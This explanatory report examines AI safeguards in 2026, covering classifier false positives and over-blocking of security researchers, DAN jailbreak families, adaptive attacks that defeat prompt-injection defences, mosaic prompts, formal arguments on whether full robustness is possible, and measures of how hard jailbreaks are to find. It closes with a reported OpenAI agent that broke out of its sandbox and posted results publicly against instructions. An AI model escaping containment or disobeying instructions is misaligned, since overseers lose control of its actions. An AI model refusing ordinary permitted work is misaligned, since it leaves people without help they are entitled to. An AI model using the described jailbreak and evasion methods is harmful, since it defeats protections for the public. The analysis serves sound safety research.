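Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unblock only behaviour inside the margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful. It put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group. A wide margin therefore leads to more reports of "successful" jailbreaks that matter little. It gives less protection against a disguise that makes a dangerous request look entirely innocent, because such a request can score below even a low threshold.

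Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 because it wanted to release the model before its classifiers could draw fine distinctions. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it would try to reduce false positives later. The margin was widest in biology, where the company blocked almost all queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone who wants to build a weapon. Legitimate research can closely resemble weapons work. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company had a commercial reason to avoid that delay, but users in other fields also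 got the model sooner.

### Why small error rates block so many harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. In an invented example, a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. After a patch, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 1%.

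| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The patch blocks 4 more harmful requests and about 5,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,250 harmless requests for each harmful one. A developer should accept this only if preventing one harmful answer is worth more than avoiding 1,250 wrong blocks. That is plainly not true for dessert recipes, but it may be for help with a biological weapon, especially if blocked users get an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of a refusal.

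If every attempt has the same chance of success, a patch that cuts the success rate from 5% to 1% raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs to get one answer from 20 to 100. Counting only the four extra requests blocked in every 100 understates this benefit against a persistent attacker.

The last row of the table depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If their share is *h*, the classifier's recall is *r* and its false positive rate is *f*, then

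precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

In the example, *h* is 0.0001 and precision before the patch is 1.9%. On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, the same classifier's precision is 99.5%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks, like OpenAI's 65%, is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm in real traffic will be correct. To estimate that, a developer needs the false positive rate on ordinary requests.

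In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, but that the balance between recall and precision could be improved. A developer that blocked whatever any one of several filters flagged would catch more attacks, but would also block all the harmless content that any of those filters flagged by mistake.

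### Over-blocking in 2026

Wrong blocks affect some users more than others. If the 5,000 extra blocks in the example all fell on 500 security engineers, each engineer would be blocked ten times on average, while most other customers would notice nothing.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in early tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the model handed about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. It also reports that another evaluator, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions are harder and more technical than everyday ones, so neither figure measures what a typical customer experienced.

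Security specialists complained about the guardrails within days of the launch. One wrote on X that "even asking for a code review" set them off, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The June open letter against the export controls also called the safeguards overprotective. More than 150 people had signed it by the time SANS, a security training organisation, described it. But some specialists accepted the approach. Suiche, who works at the AI security start-up Tolmo, thought it better to block too many people at launch and relax the guardrails over time.

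The complaints continued into the autumn. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it made the repair. He could have applied for an exemption from the safeguards, but he objected to waiting several business days, giving up any data-retention exemption and handing over an identity document with no assurance of approval. He turned to GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, which confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the repair.

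This is one angry account, and some of what the engineer wanted goes beyond what Anthropic allows all users. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* states that all users may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues, but that classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. He also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his services, which is exploit validation. The document warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

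His account supports the argument that strict safeguards can push defenders towards less guarded models. It also suggests that the block achieved little, because an attacker could have used GLM 5.3 for the same task. Nobody appears to have counted how many defenders switch models for this reason, or how many leave a flaw unfixed.

### Loosening a safeguard

A developer can loosen a safeguard as well as tighten it. Raising the threshold for blocking lets through more harmful requests along with more harmless ones, whereas a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more attacks.

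Anthropic described its August 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards as a gain in accuracy. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Staff then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced these handoffs by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

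Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests that each version missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier is more accurate or just more permissive. In August, the company applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* noted that the company was widening access in the same period that scientists used AI to design working viruses. If the new classifier misses even a few more serious requests, the harm could outweigh the benefit of avoiding many false positives. The case for looser rules is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same capability to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. OpenAI said it offered GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities widely because, in its tests, the model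 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that this advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking.

Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 than from the previous ones on Fable 5. Some of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Requests that the classifier correctly blocked under the old rules are now permitted, so the 60% does not measure how much more accurate it became. Before the release, two outside organisations tested the new safeguards, which also went through automated tests by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

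Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic trained the July classifier to block their technique, and two months later the company let every user of the new model ask for much of the same help directly.

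## Why new workarounds follow a patch

Testers can confirm that a patch blocks the reported attack and the variants they thought to try. Attackers then look for variants the testers missed, and have been finding them since shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### "Do Anything Now"

The first patching cycle the public could follow involved a family of prompts called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The earliest DAN prompt they found appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later.

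The researchers grouped the prompts into 131 families by similar wording. Small families circulated for 42 days on average and large ones for 208 days. One of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. These figures measure how long people kept sharing a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because of OpenAI's patches. Another family combined several techniques, and its prompts were about twice the length of DAN's.

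Shen and colleagues then tested prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. The model often answered questions on some of the milder subjects, such as financial advice, without any jailbreak.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak prompt | Success of the best prompt |
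|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

After the November update, users had less success with a typical jailbreak prompt than with simply asking the question. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of these prompts. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the prompts, whatever the user was asking for.

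Users can easily get around a safeguard like that by rewording the prompt. When the researchers altered 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7% respectively. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original prompt's success rate. But rewording helped the average prompt much less, raising its success rate to between 27% and 39%, still below the rate for asking directly. The update therefore made most of the prompts less effective even after rewording, and the remaining danger came from the few that became effective again.

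OpenAI may never have seen some of the other prompts. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post theirs publicly, to avoid detection, and that family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

### Safety training covers less than the model understands

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first well-known explanation of why safety training fails. It proposed two causes, mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

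Mismatched generalization results from the order in which developers train a model. The model first learns many languages, codes and styles from an enormous amount of text. The developer then uses far fewer examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the cooking assistant's developer wrote all its refusal examples in plain English. The assistant may understand a request for a cake recipe in Welsh verse, but nothing in its refusal training resembles that request. A patch adds some Welsh verse to the refusal examples but doesn't cover the other unusual forms a request could take.

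Competing objectives arise because developers train models to be helpful as well as safe, and penalise them for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can exploit this by wording a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. Developers can't remove this weakness entirely, because customers want a model that follows instructions.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the first explanation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. If refusal training covers each technique but not the combination, the combination should work. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of techniques, which helps explain how FAR.AI could create hundreds of universal jailbreaks from about 60 published techniques.

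Both explanations fit the evidence, but researchers have not settled the matter. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and notes that the specific reasons for many failures are still poorly understood. An engineer who patches a failure without knowing why the attack worked can't be sure which other attacks work for the same reason.

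### The attacker moves last

A developer has to finish a safeguard before releasing it, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps attackers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 well-known defences, two meant to stop jailbreaks and ten meant to stop prompt injection.

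Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, selected the best, and used the results to propose better ones. Against one defence, Data Sentinel, the attacking model failed completely at first. Midway through its training it found a few prompts that partly worked, and it soon refined them into a reliable attack.

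The designers of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows what each defence was supposed to achieve and any earlier figure that Nasr and colleagues discuss separately.

| Defence | Original claim or earlier result | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking trusted text keeps the model on its task; as low as 1% against fixed attacks | Over 95% |
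| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request keeps the model on its task; as low as 1% against fixed attacks | Over 95% |
| RPO | An optimised prompt prevents harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks makes the model resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks makes the model resist injected instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Similar training protects agents; 2% against fixed attacks | 96% |
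| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter detects attacks | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate filter detects attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test reveals injected instructions; almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Running the task a second time reveals injected instructions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

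The 1% figures come from the researchers' own test with fixed attacks, so in those two rows the same team measured both numbers.

People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 of the researchers' challenges. On a set of challenges that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively in 100%. A developer that tests its patches only with automated attacks will therefore miss some attacks that a person would find.

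These results don't show how easily a criminal could break a given product. The researchers used large amounts of computing power and gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a company can hide. They tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. Some safeguards also do much better against skilled people, as Anthropic's exchange classifier did against red-teamers who could adapt their attacks.

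Image-recognition researchers had the same problem earlier. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, among others, broke published defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. They often used variants of simple, well-known attacks. Carlini, who worked on the 2018 study, and Tramèr both worked on the 2025 study. They and their co-authors complain that tests of language-model defences are now less rigorous than tests of image defences were ten years ago.

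One method that gave image classifiers meaningful protection was to keep generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier during training, so that it learned to resist attacks of that type. In the patching method of Peng and colleagues, however, a language model writes all the variants before retraining begins, without information about which ones the new classifier would miss. Sangfor's system is somewhat closer to the successful method because it concentrates on the current classifier's mistakes.

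### One success is enough

An attacker can try many variants and needs only one to work, so the developer has to stop them all. To limit the chance of even one success to 10%, a safeguard must block about 99.9% of attempts if the attacker makes 100 independent ones, and about 99.99% if the attacker makes 1,000. An attacker can make ten times as many attempts with a simple program, but to keep the same limit, the developer must then cut the share of attempts that succeed by about nine-tenths.

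Those last gaps are also the hardest to close. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected looked like ordinary office instructions. The filters could not have caught them without also blocking a lot more harmless text.

Attackers can also share the work. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only once. But 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. A few persistent people can therefore supply others, who only need to copy the text.

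But this argument doesn't account for the traces that repeated attempts leave in the developer's logs. Also, one success is enough for someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot, but someone building a weapon would need sustained help and could lose access before getting all of it.

### Splitting harmful work into harmless parts

Sometimes an attacker can split a forbidden request into permitted ones, without disguising anything. A user of the cooking assistant could ask how to beat butter with sugar, how long to bake a sponge and how to make icing, each in a separate conversation. Each answer is allowed, but together they explain how to make a cake. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call such requests "mosaic prompts" and show that the same approach can work for malicious software, whose individual functions often have ordinary uses. They credit Isaac Asimov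 with an early version of the idea. In one of his novels, several robots poison someone by each carrying out a step that seems innocent.

A harmful task split into harmless-looking requests is hard to patch against because the classifier is right to allow each request on its own. If the developer blocks one of them, everyone who wants that help for an ordinary purpose loses it, and the attacker may be able to get it elsewhere. A safeguard that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect a task spread across several. Reviewers can use logs to connect the conversations if they come from one account, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts or several companies' models.

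The method is seriously limited because the attacker must already know which parts to ask for and how to put them together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore helps a skilled programmer more than a beginner, who would need the model to supply the plan as well.

AI agents may make the problem worse because they routinely divide large jobs into small steps. CybersecAsia reports that researchers led by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found a "workflow-level jailbreak" in which no single request is clearly harmful. It affects programming tools such as GitHub Copilot.

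### Methods carry over between models

A patch protects one company's model, but the technique it blocks often works on others. Shen and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that people had written for ChatGPT and tried them on other developers' models. The best prompts succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, 97% on ChatGLM from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and 95% on Vicuna, a model with published weights. They also succeeded 94% of the time on Databricks' Dolly, but that result means little because Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

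After one company blocks a technique, attackers can keep improving it on other models. One Discord user who refined 36 prompts started with GPT-3.5 and quickly moved to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The similarity between models could also help developers. If the same prompt gets past the safeguards on five companies' models, the first company to discover it could warn the other four before attackers use it against them. Unclear bounty terms may keep outside researchers from giving similar warnings.

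### Is full robustness impossible?

These causes explain why workarounds are common, but some researchers make the stronger claim that no safeguard could stop them all. The main support for this claim comes from three groups of formal results, each of which depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, *P*₋, and a well-behaved part, *P*₊:

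*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

The weight α is the share of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. The researchers assume that α is greater than zero, that *P*₋ behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that its sentences differ from those of *P*₊ by at least a certain amount, β. Each sentence in a prompt that is typical of *P*₋ then shifts the mixture towards *P*₋. They prove that some prompt of about

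(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as *P*₋, where ε is the small gap that remains.

This result is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 3.1, and the attacker needs one more sentence. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models. In an experiment with Llama 2, a prompt of roughly three sentences was enough to make the model express disagreeable attitudes.

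The theorem describes a model on its own, without a classifier that could block the prompt. It doesn't apply if training removes the bad behaviour completely (α is zero), though it is hard to see how a developer could confirm this. Even when a short prompt exists, it may be hard to find. The researchers took their sentences from a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, and someone attacking a private model wouldn't have such a copy. They suggest that limiting prompt length might help, since it takes longer prompts to make better-trained models misbehave, but by their formula the required length grows slowly.

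Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments about filters on Rice's theorem. This 1953 result implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way, so no filter can reliably recognise all malicious code. As the researchers note, the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but antivirus companies face a similar difficulty in practice.

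Their other argument applies to texts of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user describes, that the filter sees only the answer, and that the filter must block an encoded answer whenever it would block the original. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden text in a code that only the user knows, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

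This is a good argument against relying on an output classifier alone. It is much weaker against a classifier that also reads the prompt, because the user has to explain the code there. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result doesn't cover such systems, which include Anthropic's exchange classifier. They conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

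The most recent argument is a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. NIST announced it on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. It appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* (Vassilev, 2026). The full proof is in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

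In the preprint, Vassilev considers a "checker" that verifies proofs, and statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for some very large *n*. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and output the prompt. But this program would be much shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement. So for large *n* there are true statements of this form that the checker can never verify. Vassilev then concludes, in a single sentence, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

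That conclusion does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev also takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A policy that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample, because no prompt evades it, although it is useless. Glukhov and colleagues allow for this case, whereas Vassilev's proof doesn't require the system to remain useful. NIST's claim may still be true of any useful system, and experience so far supports it.

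Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates, and preparation to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, advice that doesn't depend on his proof. The proof contains no method for finding a bypass, and he argues that each update makes attackers' task harder because old prompts may stop working. According to NIST's announcement, he wants developers to reach the point where finding a new bypass takes more resources than attackers have.

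Even if a valid proof showed that a bypass always exists, a safeguard could still be too hard to break in practice. Every encrypted file has a key that an attacker could in principle guess, but with a modern cipher the guessing would take far longer than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept a defence as secure if breaking it takes more computation than current technology can provide, but not if it fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. Cryptographers can calculate how many keys an attacker would have to try, but nobody can yet do the same for the prompts that might get past a safeguard. Developers therefore have to estimate how hard a safeguard is to break by paying people to attack it.

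## Whether circumvention is getting harder

Expert testers still get past nearly every safeguard they attack, but breaking the best-defended models now takes them hours of original work, while earlier models took minutes. Only a few developers have made this progress, mostly in the subjects they guard most heavily, and attackers can use other developers' models instead.

### Measuring difficulty

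Testers often report how long an expert needs to find a working jailbreak. Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute uses this measure, calls it a "pretty rough metric". An expert who already knows a suitable trick may finish in minutes, and an hour of a specialist's time is worth more than an hour of a beginner's. The monetary cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to compare across models, but published figures usually cover only the price of the model's answers, not wages or the cost of building tools.

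A third option is to count attempts, usually by reporting the attack success rate after a fixed number of queries. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring the computation an attacker uses instead, because query counts don't show that some attacks need vastly more computing power than others.

None of these figures means much unless we also know how broad the resulting jailbreak is. Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant releases a patch in the morning, and by evening someone posts a biscuit recipe they got from it. The assistant has been "broken within a day", but nobody knows whether the trick also works for cakes. Davies thinks this is why public evidence about jailbreaks seems so contradictory. A developer may report strong results for a narrow set of dangerous requests, while people on social media post harmful answers on subjects the developer guards less.

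Results depend heavily on whether a jailbreak has to work broadly, as Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 shows. The company invited people to get a model protected by its early classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four passed all eight levels, but only one used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Participants spent about 11 hours each on average, and many probably tried the same ideas, so the total is a poor guide to how long one skilled attacker would need.

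Some participants had succeeded by using codes or by swapping harmful words for harmless ones. Anthropic later designed an exchange classifier to catch these disguises. This made such attacks harder, and anyone who wanted to continue had to find a different kind.

### Expert hours

The best-known evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The Institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Davies gave two more comparisons in a talk that month, and a figure for cyber misuse followed in 2026.

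| What the testers attacked | Approximate expert time |
|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| Recent model from a well-defended developer | 5 hours |
| Recent model from a less well-defended developer | 30 minutes |
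| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse (2026) | 6 hours |

The 40-fold increase comes from a single pair of unnamed systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as an increase "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general trend. The Institute does not say whether the two systems came from the same developer, and it warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and subjects compared.

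The tester used a publicly known weakness against the earlier system, whereas the later one required a new jailbreak. Patching had therefore changed the attacker's method as well as increasing the effort required. But most of that effort falls on whoever finds the new jailbreak, not on the people they share it with.

Making models more capable has not been enough to prevent circumvention. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

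The Institute instead attributes the improvement to the effort developers put into safeguards, including extra monitoring, better safety training and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Companies made these changes at the same time, so the figures cannot show how much of the gain came from patching. These changes also explain why the gains are so uneven. A monitor built to recognise biological weapons work gives little protection against other requests, and models still answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

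The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 suggests that cyber safeguards can now take as long to break as biological ones did in 2025. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents, according to The Decoder. No earlier figure exists for the same subject and developer, so the result is not evidence of a trend.

### FAR.AI's price comparison

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares models by the price of finding a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, including role-play, encodings and fake examples in which the model has already complied. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

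The researchers tested each attack in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, they first tried the attack on eight harmful requests. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, where it again had to work on at least half to advance. To count as universal, it then had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain.

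| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. The true totals are probably higher, because in a human-checked sample the automated grading missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only about 2% of failures as successes. But the graders did not assess whether the answers were scientifically correct, so a jailbreak in this count might still give an attacker bad advice.

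FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24 for cybersecurity, Grok's weakest domain by this method. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical results do not support this. A jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to be counted, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

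A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, which in simplified form is

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

The researchers assumed that the attacker tests each attack on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and knows nothing about which techniques work best. They also adjusted for nearly identical jailbreaks. By this method, jailbreaking Grok cost $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyber. Cyber went from Grok's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four in which it failed. The models stayed in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the differences between developers are much more reliable than the exact prices.

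The $14,000 figure is a statistical limit, not the price of a jailbreak anyone found. If *n* randomly chosen attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* of the possible attacks would succeed. With 1,000 failures, that limit is 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 of these combinations could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

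The limit was also the same, about $14,200, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so we cannot use it to tell which of these safeguards is stronger. Safeguards that would withstand a million-dollar search would get the same figure as safeguards that would fail after $20,000.

### Old attacks and new filters

Xin and colleagues also found that known attacks often fail against complete systems. They tried ten published jailbreak methods on older models, including GPT-4o and several small downloadable ones, and checked whether six safety filters caught the prompts or the answers. One method, Adaptive, succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo alone, but five of the six filters caught every attempt. Studies that test attacks on a model without its filters can therefore greatly overstate the danger to users of the finished product.

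One of the six filters, PromptGuard, flagged almost every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test, so the finding that at least one filter could catch nearly every method is weak evidence that filters are useful. The results for OpenAI's o3 model are better evidence. As a filter, it let through less than 5% of attempts in most tests and cost about a cent per check, although it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts, many of which were written to resemble harmful ones.

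Most of the ten methods were designed to get past the model, not the filter. CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, got past OpenAI's standard moderation filter in 41% of attempts on GPT-4o. The study shows that adding a filter makes old attacks much less effective, but it doesn't show how long the filter would keep working once attackers designed prompts to evade it. The researchers' limited query budget also prevented them from making large numbers of attempts.

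FAR.AI's test has a similar gap, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. Running them on every model and request would have cost too much, but they are the attacks most likely to work on a well-defended model. The researchers found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had already developed one for cyber misuse. OpenAI's updates after the institute's test may explain part of the difference, but fixed attacks could also have missed a weakness that an expert found.

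In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so jailbreaking could again require less expert work. Davies had already observed that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. He expected this to continue wherever determined people had a reason to keep trying.

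Even so, the evidence for some improvement is fairly strong. The Institute's testers needed more time, and two developers' models withstood the same attacks that broke two others hundreds of times. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of testing and improvement at Anthropic and OpenAI. Gleave, one of the researchers, has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade. He was "until recently fairly bearish" about the prospects for effective defences, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with him.

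### Choosing the weakest model

An attacker who cannot break one model can try another. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the costs of breaking each model that could do the job, the cost to a well-informed attacker is the lowest of them:

cost to the attacker = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ)

Suppose Anthropic made Fable 5 so secure that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would cost $1 million. This would reduce misuse of Fable 5, but an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 would only have to pay the cost of breaking Grok.

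A model with weaker safeguards is not always much less capable. In an August 2026 comparison, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 a capability score of 53.8%, not far below Fable 5's 59.9%. On the company's separate security index, Grok scored 45.20, the lowest of the models compared, while Fable 5 scored 98.01. The index uses different tests from FAR.AI's, so it provides some independent support for the gap between the two developers' safeguards.

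The gap may have narrowed since then. A later list, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third for security with a score of 93.31. F5 Labs' scores may not be comparable between editions, and a high score does not mean that a model would pass FAR.AI's tests. But FAR.AI's prices apply only to the versions it tested in June and July, and a developer with poor safeguards can catch up by adopting methods its competitors already use.

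Biology is the most encouraging case, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four leading models it compared. An attacker who relied on fixed attacks could not have got around the safeguards by switching from one of these models to another. Attackers can still turn to downloadable models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. In its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute cited outside estimates that these models were four to eight months behind the leading private ones.

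The Institute therefore describes strong safeguards as a way to create an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that a dangerous capability exists and attackers being able to use it cheaply. In cybersecurity, for instance, software owners could use the protected model during that time to find and repair flaws. If the estimated gap is right, and downloadable models catch up in dangerous skills as quickly as in general ability, even a perfect safeguard on every private model would give defenders only four to eight months.

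## When an AI agent gets round its own restrictions

A safeguard can also fail without an outside attacker. An AI agent that cannot finish a task with its permitted tools may look for others, and a capable one may find a gap in its containment that testers didn't know about. OpenAI's agents did this repeatedly in 2026, often while the company was training or testing them. OpenAI revised its controls several times, and its accounts are detailed enough for readers to check whether each revision covered the next failure.

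### A monitor for whole sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. During limited internal use, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. It then posted its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to an internal channel.

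OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The older checks evaluated one action at a time, so they could miss harm split into steps that were each acceptable on their own.

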